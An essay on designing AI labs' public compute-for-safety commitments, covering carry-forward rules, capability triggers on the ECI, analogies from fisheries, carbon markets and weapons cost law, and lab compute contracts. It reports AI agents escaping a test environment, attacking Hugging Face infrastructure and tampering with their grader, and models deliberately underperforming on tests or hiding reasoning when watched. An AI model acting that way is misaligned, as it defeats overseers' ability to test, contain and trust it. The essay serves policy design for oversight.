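The unlimited right to carry surplus forward has caused more trouble. In 2019 the government carried 88 million tonnes of a 384-million-tonne surplus into the 2018–22 budget, against the committee's advice. It wanted the surplus tonnes in case statisticians revised the emissions baseline, and said it would release them if they weren't needed, according to Utility Week's *Government faces criticism carbon budget surplus move*. The UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* later measured emissions against the original limit of 2,544 million tonnes and found them 15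 percent below it.

That left a new surplus of 391 million tonnes, about a year's emissions and about twenty times the amount ministers could have borrowed. Very little of it came from climate policy. Gabbatiss (2024), in *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses ‘surplus’*, reports that the committee attributed about half to an unexpectedly tight cap in the EU's carbon market, and most of the rest to weak economic growth and the pandemic. Carrying it all forward would have enlarged the next budget by a fifth and let emissions rise by up to 15 percent from their 2022 level.

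Forster reminded ministers in *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over* that the committee had recommended every budget on the assumption that they would carry no surplus forward. The 2023–27 budget was also already loose because it predated Britain's net-zero target. In May 2024 the government followed the advice and gave up the surplus.

An AI commitment could produce the same kind of windfall. A lab whose chips arrive a year late will use far less compute than a yearly cap allows, without having restrained itself. If it can carry the unused allowance forward, a forecasting error lets it train more later, when each operation achieves more. Parliament allowed carrying forward to reward early action. A drafter who wants to keep that incentive can limit carrying forward to reductions that the lab chose and announced beforehand.

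## Setting triggers that act before the next review

Even with sensible margins and a yearly review, AI can improve a great deal between one December and the next. The lab in the illustrative promise therefore had a trigger that raised its safety minimum if its best model gained more than 10 points in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's models gained 11.5 points in about five months in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, according to Epoch AI, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 174 by 11 November, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

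### The parts of a trigger

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure, and on which models | The ECI score of the lab's best model, released or not |
| Level | The value that sets off the change | 191 |
| Measurer | Who runs the tests, and with what access | An outside evaluator that can test unfinished models |
| Delay | The longest time between crossing the level and the change taking effect | Six months |
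| Prescribed change | What then happens | The safety minimum rises to 25 percent |
| Switching back | What ends the change | A retest shows that the score was wrong, or an outside panel accepts new safeguards |

The delay is easy to underestimate because it has several parts. A six-month delay might consist of two months between tests, one month to run and check them, one month's notice, and two months to move chips and researchers. Having to buy the chips first adds about six months, so a trigger works better when the prescribed change uses chips the lab already has.

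Testing may also slow down when it matters most. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of compute are straining outside evaluators, while models are getting harder to measure. Access is another limit. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. A three-year trigger needs an evaluator with access and a computing budget for the full term.

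### Setting the level

The trigger has to go off early enough for the change to take effect before the danger arrives:

trigger level = danger level − (growth per month × total delay in months) − allowance for measurement error.

Suppose the change must be in force by the time AI reaches 205 on the ECI. If scores rise by 1.5 points a month, they will rise 9 points during a six-month delay. Subtracting those 9 points and another 4.9 for error puts the trigger at about 191. If scores rise twice as fast, they will rise 18 points during the delay, and the trigger falls to about 182. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month, which would put the trigger at about 193.

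That trend may already be out of date, because Fable 5.2 scored well above it. The two Fable scores imply about 2.3 points a month, but two models are weak evidence for a rate.

| Growth per month | Where the rate comes from | Trigger level | Months for AI to get there from 174 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | Epoch AI's trend | 193 | 16 |
| 1.5 points | Illustration | 191 | 11 |
| 2.3 points | Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 187 | 6 |
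| 3.0 points | Illustration, doubled | 182 | 3 |

A drafter who writes 191 into the commitment assumes that the score will keep growing by 1.5 points a month. If growth doubles to 3 points a month, the score will have reached 209 by the time the change takes effect. Growth has more than doubled before. Epoch AI finds that the leading scores rose by 6 points a year among models that don't reason step by step before answering, and by 14 once reasoning models appeared. It is therefore safer to write the formula into the commitment and recalculate the level every quarter, using the faster of the growth rates over the past six months and the past two years.

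The allowance of 4.9 is half the width of Epoch AI's 90 percent prediction interval for the leading score on 3 December 2026, which runs from 165.2 to 175.0. That interval covers how far a new model might land from the trend, which isn't the same as the error in a model's score. The interval for Fable 5's own score is narrower, at roughly 3 points either way.

I would still expect the wider figure to serve better, because capabilities arrive in jumps.

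The leading score rose from 162.5 for Fable 5 to 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a single new model can raise it by 6 or 7 points. Testing models during training makes these jumps smaller. The interval also extends further above the trend (6.2 points) than below it (3.6 points). A drafter worried about fast progress would use the upper figure, which lowers the trigger from 191 to 190.

### Where 205 comes from

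The figure of 205 comes from *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post calls on AI companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by that score, and more as capabilities grow further.

The quarter comes from nuclear power, where ptd finds that safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. ptd derives the score by comparing the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, with arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion. The theft cost about $3–6 billion and happened when the strongest public model scored 169. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points. Getting from $3–6 billion to $700 billion takes 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points, so danger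 would reach the scale of Chernobyl at a score between 203 and 208.

The Binance theft is a poor basis for this calculation. *Binance lost $6.3bn to hackers. So how secure is blockchain?* (The National, 2026) reports that the thieves took $6.3 billion and got in partly through a fake job offer. *Hakeri tokom ove godine ukrali 8,7 milijardi dolara u kriptovalutama* (Forbes, 2026) reports that North Korean hackers spent months working their way in, and used Binance's internal AI tool to reach more engineers and get access to the system that approves transfers. AI helped them, but the size of the loss depended on how much money that system controlled, and nothing links the loss to a model that scored 169.

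The assumption that danger doubles every 5 points is no more certain. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon, but Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise in step with the index. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same method would give a score of about 238 to 248, and if it doubled every 2.5 points, 186 to 189. The problem with the nuclear comparison is that a reactor's safety budget mostly buys equipment that engineers know how to build, whereas safety compute goes to research that may not work.

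ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and that the demand is too weak. The AI Futures Project's model places AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything at 210, which is only about four months after 205 at Epoch AI's trend. The argument for the proposal is mainly political: companies might accept a modest promise with a definite number in it, and it would set a precedent. That is a good reason to copy its form. For the number, a drafter would do better to test for the particular danger, for example by measuring which defended networks a model can break into.

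### Choosing an indicator that will still work

Models can become too capable for an indicator to measure. Mowshowitz reports in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that METR estimated a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly a year of progress at the rate the AI Futures Project estimated in April. The result was also at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, so a trigger set at 40 hours might not go off reliably for any model. The 80 percent horizon is the better choice for a commitment because this model's was still under four hours, well within the measurable range.

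The ECI has no maximum, but its scale could change. Epoch AI set the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revisit those values. A drafter can guard against this by defining the danger level relative to the two models. For example, a score of 205 is above GPT-5's score by 2.75 times the gap between the two models. Adding new benchmarks could still change the models' relative scores, so the commitment should also name the version of the index.

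A general index may also miss the capability that matters. Epoch AI found that AI progress has clearly accelerated since 2024 on several measures, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. A trigger for automated AI research should therefore include research tasks without a clear right answer, even though they are slower and more expensive to grade.

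According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, OpenAI favours perplexity as an indicator and has published the figures for its own models over time. A lab can calculate perplexity during training, without asking the model to attempt a task. But the published figures are for base models, so they would miss any capability that later stages of training add.

### Minimums that move with capability

The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the minimum compute shares accordingly. It suggests using an index such as the ECI, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for.

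For the lab with the 15 percent promise, such a rule might keep the minimum at 15 percent up to a score of 181, then add one percentage point for every ECI point until it reaches 25 percent at 191. A measurement error of three points would move the minimum by at most three percentage points, compared with as many as ten if the whole increase came in a single step at 191. The gradual increase also gives the lab less reason to hold a model's score just under a threshold.

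*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes something similar for automated AI research. They work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and aren't sure that slowing AI down would be worth the downsides. If slowing down becomes necessary, they would first define the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would lose little if the danger never appeared.

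Regulators would need to know what is happening inside companies to operate such a threshold. Fist and colleagues describe two bills from the summer of 2026 that would help. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can materially speed up AI research.

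Companies have written triggers of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies on how they test for severe risks and respond to them. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests whenever effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The 2024 version kept the fourfold rule and lengthened the other interval to six months. (Anthropic rewrote the policy again in 2026.)

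If training compute grows 3.55-fold a year and better algorithms have the same effect as doubling it every nine months, effective compute quadruples in about seven and a half months. At those rates, the six-month limit would usually come first. The fourfold rule matters when progress speeds up, and it can account for better algorithms, which a limit on FLOP misses. Its weakness is that Anthropic calculated effective compute itself, using information outsiders couldn't see. The rule also required only a new round of tests. A false alarm would therefore lead only to unnecessary testing, but for the rule to be useful, the test results still had to lead to action.

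Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing proposed triggers that several companies would share. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, it would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer could continue. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat an agreement between competitors to slow development as an illegal restriction of output, whatever its motive. A company can adopt a trigger alone without that legal risk, but a shared trigger probably needs the government's involvement.

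### OpenAI's pause in 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Most ran on an unreleased research model. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and stopped work on its next model, Astra.

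Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a different reason for a pause. In this account, OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking and halted its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. This may be a separate pause or another explanation of the same one.

On the available evidence, the pause was a decision by management, as neither account mentions a written rule that required OpenAI to stop. One rule that might have been relevant was in OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which called for a halt to development if a model reached a "Critical" level of capability before the company had specified adequate safeguards. That rule concerned what a model could do, so an escape alone wouldn't have triggered it, though exceptional hacking skill might have.

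OpenAI's managers acted, and a written trigger might have been slower or missed the incident. But the managers could also decide alone when to restart. The outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, according to Rodriguez, and the company released it anyway.

An incident makes a good trigger because nobody has to forecast a score. A clause for the illustrative lab could read: "If a model attacks any computer system outside its test environment, the lab will stop reinforcement learning within 24 hours. It may restart once an outside assessor has found the cause and confirmed the fix." The assessor should have a deadline, so that a minor incident can't stop training for a year.

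### Fish, carbon and weapons

Fishery managers have used triggers for decades. On the west coast of the United States, the permitted catch of most bottom-dwelling species starts to shrink when scientists estimate that the spawning stock is below 40 percent of its unfished size, and reaches zero at 10 percent. Cod in the Gulf of Alaska also have a fixed cutoff of 20 percent, below which managers must close the main federal fishery.

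A marine heatwave between 2014 and 2016 devastated that cod stock. Managers cut the catch limit by about 80 percent for 2018 and closed the fishery in 2020. They followed the rule despite strong commercial interests, but the cut came late, partly because the main survey took place only every second year. An AI trigger would also act late if it relied on infrequent tests.

Canada relied more on judgment with its northern cod. Scientists advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, and the minister set 235,000. The government closed the fishery in 1992 and kept the commercial ban until 2024. The scientists had also overestimated the stock for years, partly because they relied on commercial boats' catch rates, which stayed high while the boats fished the last dense shoals. A regulator that relies on AI companies' own test scores could be misled in much the same way.

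The EU's carbon market has had an automatic stability reserve since 2019. The EU withholds some permits from auction when companies hold more than 833 million unused emission permits, and releases 100 million when they hold fewer than 400 million. The wide gap between the two levels keeps the reserve from switching back and forth. At first the EU withheld 24 percent of the whole surplus as soon as it passed 833 million, so one extra permit could remove 200 million from auctions. Legislators replaced this sudden jump with a gradual increase in 2023.

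The surplus fell from about 1.65 billion permits at the end of 2018 to about 1.1 billion at the end of 2023, although other changes to the market contributed. But the reserve is slow because the EU counts permits at the end of December and adjusts the auctions from the following September to the August after that, 8 to 20 months later. If Epoch AI's trend continued, leading AI models would gain 9 to 23 points in that time.

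Under the American defence department's cost trigger, the people who want a programme decide whether to continue it. The Nunn-McCurdy law puts a weapons programme in critical breach if its cost per unit rises 25 percent above the current baseline or 50 percent above the original one. Congress added the test against the original baseline in 2006 because programmes had been resetting the current one. Since 2009 the law has presumed that a programme in critical breach will end unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential, has no cheaper alternative and meets several other tests.

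Most programmes that breach the limit get the certificate. The Sentinel nuclear missile breached it in January 2024, and by July its estimated cost had risen 81 percent, to about $141 billion, but the Pentagon still certified it. The trigger has some value even so, because it brings the overrun to Congress's attention and forces a restructuring. But a lab whose own board could waive its trigger should expect most breaches to be waived. The commitment should also measure growth from the original baseline, so that the lab can't avoid a trigger by resetting the starting point every year.

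### Acting on weak evidence

If a false alarm causes a loss of *F* and acting too late causes a loss of *L*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *F* / (*F* + *L*). If *L* is 19 times *F*, the threshold is 5 percent.

The same ratio can set the error allowance. If errors follow a bell curve and 4.9 points is half the width of a 90 percent interval, the true score will be more than 4.9 points above the measured one about 5 percent of the time. A 4.9-point allowance therefore suits someone who considers lateness 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If they consider it 99 times as bad, the allowance grows to 6.9 points and the trigger moves from 191 to 189. If they consider it four times as bad, the allowance is 2.5 points and the trigger is about 193.5.

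The harm from a false alarm depends on the prescribed change. Suppose a lab in Gan's scenario raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent for six months and then learns that the score was wrong. If the compute came from capability research, that research ran at about 77 percent of its former pace, so the lab lost roughly six weeks of progress. If it came from customers, development dates didn't change, but customers had little more than half their usual share. In both cases the lab gained some extra safety research. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing before anyone knew how well safety research works did little harm unless the research also advanced capabilities.

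A false alarm does more harm if it stops training altogether, because the pause builds up an overhang that speeds up progress afterwards, as felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* An early pause can therefore use up political goodwill and gain little time at the dangerous stage. Instead, felipecalerof prefers caps that can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. Weak evidence justifies more frequent tests or a larger safety share, but a full stop should require stronger evidence, such as a confirmed escape.

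Waiting for certainty is also dangerous. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. This is the main reason to make tightening automatic. A company can reverse an unnecessary increase in safety compute but not the theft of a dangerous model. The company also has the most to lose when a trigger goes off and knows the most about the model, so it is in a strong position to talk everyone else out of acting. Loosening can wait for a decision because delaying it usually wastes only money or time.

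A drawback of automatic tightening is that false alarms accumulate. If each quarterly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in three years is 46 percent. Without a way to reverse the tightening, the lab would probably come to regard the trigger as arbitrary. A prompt retest by a second evaluator helps, especially if it uses different tasks. The lab should apply the tightening while it waits for the result.

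Switching back is also different for AI than for fish, because a fish stock can recover but the best model a lab has built doesn't become less capable. A lower score on a later test usually means that one of the tests was wrong. The only good reasons to loosen a commitment are a corrected measurement or evidence that the same capability has become less dangerous, for example because new safeguards have held up against determined attempts to break them.

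### Scores that are too low on purpose

The error allowance assumes that scores are as likely to be too high as too low. That assumption fails if a model or company underperforms deliberately. Rodriguez notes that researchers have caught models doing badly on tests after working out that a good result would prevent their deployment. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. An allowance of 4.9 points isn't enough if a model can hide 10, and a more capable model may be able to hide more.

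The AI Futures Project thinks auditors can probably detect whether a company has trained its model to underperform. They could train a copy of the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities. They could also have AI auditors check the company's research for signs that it trained the model this way. Both methods need deep access to the company, and neither has much of a track record with the strongest models.

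A drafter can also add indicators that don't depend on how well the model performs on a test, such as the effective compute used in training or the share of the lab's research that AI already does. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a model scores poorly on research tasks while doing most of a lab's research, the test probably understates its ability. The trigger should go off when any one indicator crosses its threshold, although each extra indicator adds some false alarms.

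Companies can also avoid a trigger in simpler ways, such as postponing a test, giving evaluators an older version of a model, or stopping training just below the trigger level and adding capabilities later with better tools. The commitment should therefore cover the strongest version the company uses, along with its tools. If the company hasn't provided a valid score within 30 days of the due date, the trigger should count as met.

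## Writing flexibility into contracts for chips and data centres

When a trigger raises a lab's safety minimum, the lab only has to reallocate its existing chips. It usually agreed to pay for those chips years earlier, and its public promises don't change those contracts. Tightening a commitment can therefore be cheap or ruinous, depending on the terms the lab negotiated with its suppliers.

### Who pays for chips that nobody needs

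A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. Other terms can make the commitment more flexible. An expansion option lets the buyer add capacity later on terms agreed at signing, and a renewal right lets it extend a short contract. A substitution right lets it switch to newer chips, while a resale right lets it pass capacity on to someone else. A delivery condition releases the buyer if the supplier is late, and a termination payment lets the buyer leave early.

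Suppose a lab expects to need $1 billion of computing a year for five years, but after two years it needs only half. The unneeded half would cost $1.5 billion over the remaining three years. Suppose also that another customer would take it for 60 percent of the original price.

| Contract term | Lab's loss | Supplier's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay, no resale | $1,500 million | None |
| Take-or-pay, resale allowed | $600 million | None |
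| Exit for 30 percent of the remaining payments | $450 million | $150 million |
| Exit on 90 days' notice | $125 million | $550 million |
| Two-year contract with a right to renew | None | $600 million |

The total loss is largest in the first row because the chips sit idle for three years. In the other rows, somebody else soon uses them, and the contract mostly determines how the lab and the supplier split the remaining loss.

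Labs often can't resell the compute they have contracted for. According to Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), compute contracts often forbid the buyer to transfer them without the provider's consent, and some rule out transfers to the provider's competitors. The law firm also warns that a low price on old chips is worth little if the work soon has to move to new ones. Changing the specification late can delay delivery. The cloud company IREN postponed some deliveries from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027 after Microsoft asked for changes to the network design, The Indian Express reported. A substitution clause should state who pays for that kind of delay.

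Suppliers charge for flexibility. Suppose flexible capacity costs 25 percent more than firm capacity, but the lab pays for it only when it needs it. Flexible capacity is then cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is below 80 percent (1 / 1.25). If the lab could resell unneeded firm capacity for 60 percent of its price, the threshold would fall to about 62 percent. A lab should therefore sign firm contracts for the capacity it would need almost however AI capabilities develop, and pay extra for flexibility on the rest.

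### What Anthropic signed

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 and its amendments describe such contracts in unusual detail. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November the company had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

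The table lists contracts from firmest to loosest, using figures mainly from Tom's Hardware. The Google figure is the higher one, taken from the November amendment and reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
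| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in five-year chip leases | Only after a default |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | If Nscale misses delivery or availability targets, or commits a material breach. Anthropic pays only for capacity it has accepted |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure a building lease in time |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

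The SpaceX and Google commitments are for almost the same amount, but their exit terms are very different. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic can leave the SpaceX contract by paying for three more months, whereas it owes Google the whole minimum. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, leaving SpaceX would cost about $9.3 billion, or 8 percent of that contract's headline figure.

Anthropic's accounts also show that short contracts are expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 it obtained $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than comparable multi-year compute. It attributed its $567 million operating loss for the quarter mainly to this compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation-matching programme. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar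 of revenue. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the short-term premium, so a drafter can't use it in the 80 percent calculation.

About $213.8 billion of the commitments listed on 2 November were conditional or open to termination, almost a quarter of the total at that date. But these made up only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year. If AI progress is fast, Anthropic will have to respond while nearly all its payments are fixed. It also does not control all the conditions, since some depend on whether a supplier can find financing, a building or a permit.

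Anthropic's customers have far more freedom than Anthropic does. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A company in that position will find it hard to accept any safety rule that reduces its sales.

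### What buyers revised in 2025 and 2026

The largest revision was to a target. In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, according to Techzine. The two figures cover different periods. Spread evenly, the first is $175 billion a year, and the second is $120 billion a year if it covers 2026 to 2030, about 31 percent less. If OpenAI had always planned to spend more in the later years, the real cut is smaller. *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* (Chivers, 2026) uses the same $600 billion for spending commitments OpenAI made in 2025, so press reports don't consistently separate the company's targets from its contracts.

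OpenAI's plans in Norway also changed before they became binding. In 2025 it announced that it would take about half of a 230-megawatt data centre near Narvik, but it never reached an agreement with Nscale, the cloud company involved. Microsoft took the capacity and expanded its own contract at the site by more than 30,000 Nvidia chips. OpenAI will now rent the capacity through Microsoft, under an existing agreement to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI's withdrawal didn't remove the chips, which matters to anyone tracking whether the AI industry is slowing down.

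Microsoft made its own changes mostly by letting rights expire. It declined to renew a multi-year 2023 contract with Oracle, partly because Oracle's chips were an older generation, and by November 2026 it had been switching off the rented capacity for months, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Indian Express. Oracle now has to find other customers for the chips, and says demand for older chips remains strong.

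Microsoft also chose not to use an option that would have more than doubled its computing at an Nscale site in Texas, Asianet Newsable reported. The original contract continues, but Nscale loses the growth it might have hoped for. Microsoft made that choice before Nscale filed to go public in September 2026. In October it also pulled out of a deal to anchor Nscale's main British project, after delays pushed the expected date for power supply into the 2030s.

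Anthropic may also soon use a contractual exit. On 19 November the analyst Nick Patience wrote that the company could end the $34.9 billion part of the Lambda contract because Lambda had missed its lease deadline.

No buyer in these cases is known to have broken a take-or-pay minimum. The buyers had no contract, had reached the end of one, or mostly seem to have used an exit they already had. This is weak evidence that the minimums bind, because demand for compute has been strong and many of the largest minimums have years to run.

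### When the chip seller guarantees the demand

Nvidia has taken on some of the risk that data centres stay empty. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* explains how its guarantees work. When lenders fear that a small cloud company's planned data centre will attract too few customers, Nvidia guarantees a minimum revenue and takes a share of any revenue above it. If the minimum equals the rent on 30 percent of the building and customers rent only 20 percent, Nvidia covers the difference.

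These guarantees typically last six years and totalled $36 billion on 26 July 2026. In August the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, partly because cloud companies objected to renting only to customers that Nvidia approved. Nvidia denied pausing the programme. By November Nvidia was calling its support "disciplined and selective", and its commitments would apply only once a cloud company had its own financing and working capacity, according to Patience.

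Broadcom has made a similar promise to lenders who are financing chips for Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount and the equipment's sale price. If Anthropic owed $10 billion and the chips sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would be $2.75 billion short. The chips might sell badly because they are Google's specialised design, which fewer companies can use than Nvidia's.

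Guarantees like these make data centres easier to build, but they also mean more companies lose money if a government later limits compute. Chip makers and banks would then have reasons to oppose the limit, even if the labs supported it.

### Clauses tied to capability or conduct

The best-known contract term tied to AI capability was in OpenAI's original agreement with Microsoft. It excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore gain commercially by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft had a strong incentive to dispute the declaration.

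The two companies rewrote the deal in October 2025 to require an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The second change matters at least as much as the first, because less money now depends on the panel's decision and there is less reason to dispute it. In April 2026 they rewrote the deal again, capping the revenue OpenAI shares with Microsoft and making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, as Chivers reported. The cap is a dollar amount, so it applies without anyone having to define AGI.

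A reported conduct clause is much less certain. In May 2026 Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX could reclaim its compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", according to *Anthropic's compute week* in the newsletter sensemaker. SpaceX's description of the deal for investors, which Simon Willison (2026) quotes, includes no such condition. Under the terms it describes, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also reports. Musk may have meant an unpublished term or this right to leave, which requires no proof of harm.

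Musk later gave a more ordinary reason for keeping the deal short, saying that SpaceX "might need the compute back" (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). By 17 November, nobody had reported a cancellation notice from either side (Infobae, 2026, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*). SpaceX trains its own AI models, so it could gain by taking capacity away from a rival. A supplier that competes with its customer is a poor judge of whether the customer's AI has caused harm, so if a contract includes a conduct clause, an outside assessor should decide whether it applies.

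Conditions that anyone can measure cause fewer disputes. Owen (2026), a construction lawyer, suggests in *Pop goes the compute* that a data-centre contract could let the owner convert halls to other uses, at prices agreed beforehand, once utilisation has stayed below 50 percent for a set period. But an easily measured condition can still reward the wrong thing. Amazon will lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each available once Anthropic reaches a compute-capacity milestone, according to Mint's *Explained*. Anthropic can also pay some of its Broadcom leases with up to $42 billion of notes. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the interest rate on these notes rises from 9 to 13 percent, which adds about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. If Anthropic slowed down for safety reasons and lost sales, its borrowing could become more expensive just as its income fell.

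### What this means for public commitments

A public rule can reduce how much compute a lab uses, or it can change what the lab uses it for. If payments are roughly proportional to capacity, a rule that left a fifth of Anthropic's compute idle in the year to September 2027 would waste about $14 billion. Moving the same fifth from capability research to safety research wouldn't change what suppliers receive, but it would slow the lab's capability research.

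Anthropic could make such a move fairly easily. It already runs its compute as one shared resource, and its software distributes work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Its contracts could still restrict how it uses that compute, and Mayer Brown advises checking contracts for limits on security testing and prohibited uses of AI. Safety researchers who test whether a model can break into computer networks might need the supplier's permission, which the lab should obtain before it signs the contract.

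A cap on the size of training runs falls between these cases, since the lab could probably sell the spare capacity now. In a November 2026 survey that Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude had hit usage or capacity limits in the previous 30 days. That demand could shrink if a capped lab fell behind its rivals, and customers who can leave at short notice would leave first. The cap therefore costs a lab least when it applies to every competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

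Anthropic's compute commitments kept growing, awkwardly, after Dario Amodei called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities. Rijo reports that the company has also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress in its own safety policy. The purchases are consistent with Amodei's call, since more compute can serve more customers, but they make any later limit on total compute more expensive.

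A lab can keep that price down by committing to buildings early and chips late. Anthropic already does this in part under a plan called Anthropic Direct, securing data-centre space early and waiting to commit to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Owen recommends something similar for construction: an umbrella contract that sets the prices and lets the owner separately order each phase of perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts. A drafter could schedule these decisions just after the public commitment's reviews. For example, if an outside panel resets the lab's limits every December, the lab would order its next phase in January.

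Contracts that the lab has to sign earlier could include this clause: "If a law limits how much of this capacity the buyer may use, the buyer may postpone up to a third of its yearly minimum for two years, and will pay the supplier's unavoidable costs in the meantime." The supplier would lose some profit and presumably charge for the risk. The two sides should define unavoidable costs before signing. Owen notes that owners who cancel a building project want to pay only for clearing the site plus a modest part of the lost profit, while contractors try to recover everything they have invested.

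Extending the clause to a lab's voluntary promises is harder, because a lab that regretted a purchase could announce a new safety limit to avoid paying. To prevent this, the clause could apply only when an outside panel tightened a promise that the lab had published before signing. The supplier would then know which promises the clause covered, and the lab couldn't invoke it alone.

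## Checking the spending and limiting who may loosen the commitment

A lab that promised 15 percent of its compute to safety research might quietly devote only 9 percent, or it might openly lower the commitment to 9 percent. Audits help against a hidden shortfall, but an open reduction calls for rules about who may change the commitment.

Quiet shortfalls are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's shortfall on its 20 percent pledge became public only because insiders talked to a journalist.

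### Keeping accounts of compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies account for compute roughly as they account for money.

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, who started the job, and the model or data it used. It also links to any other jobs that this one launched.
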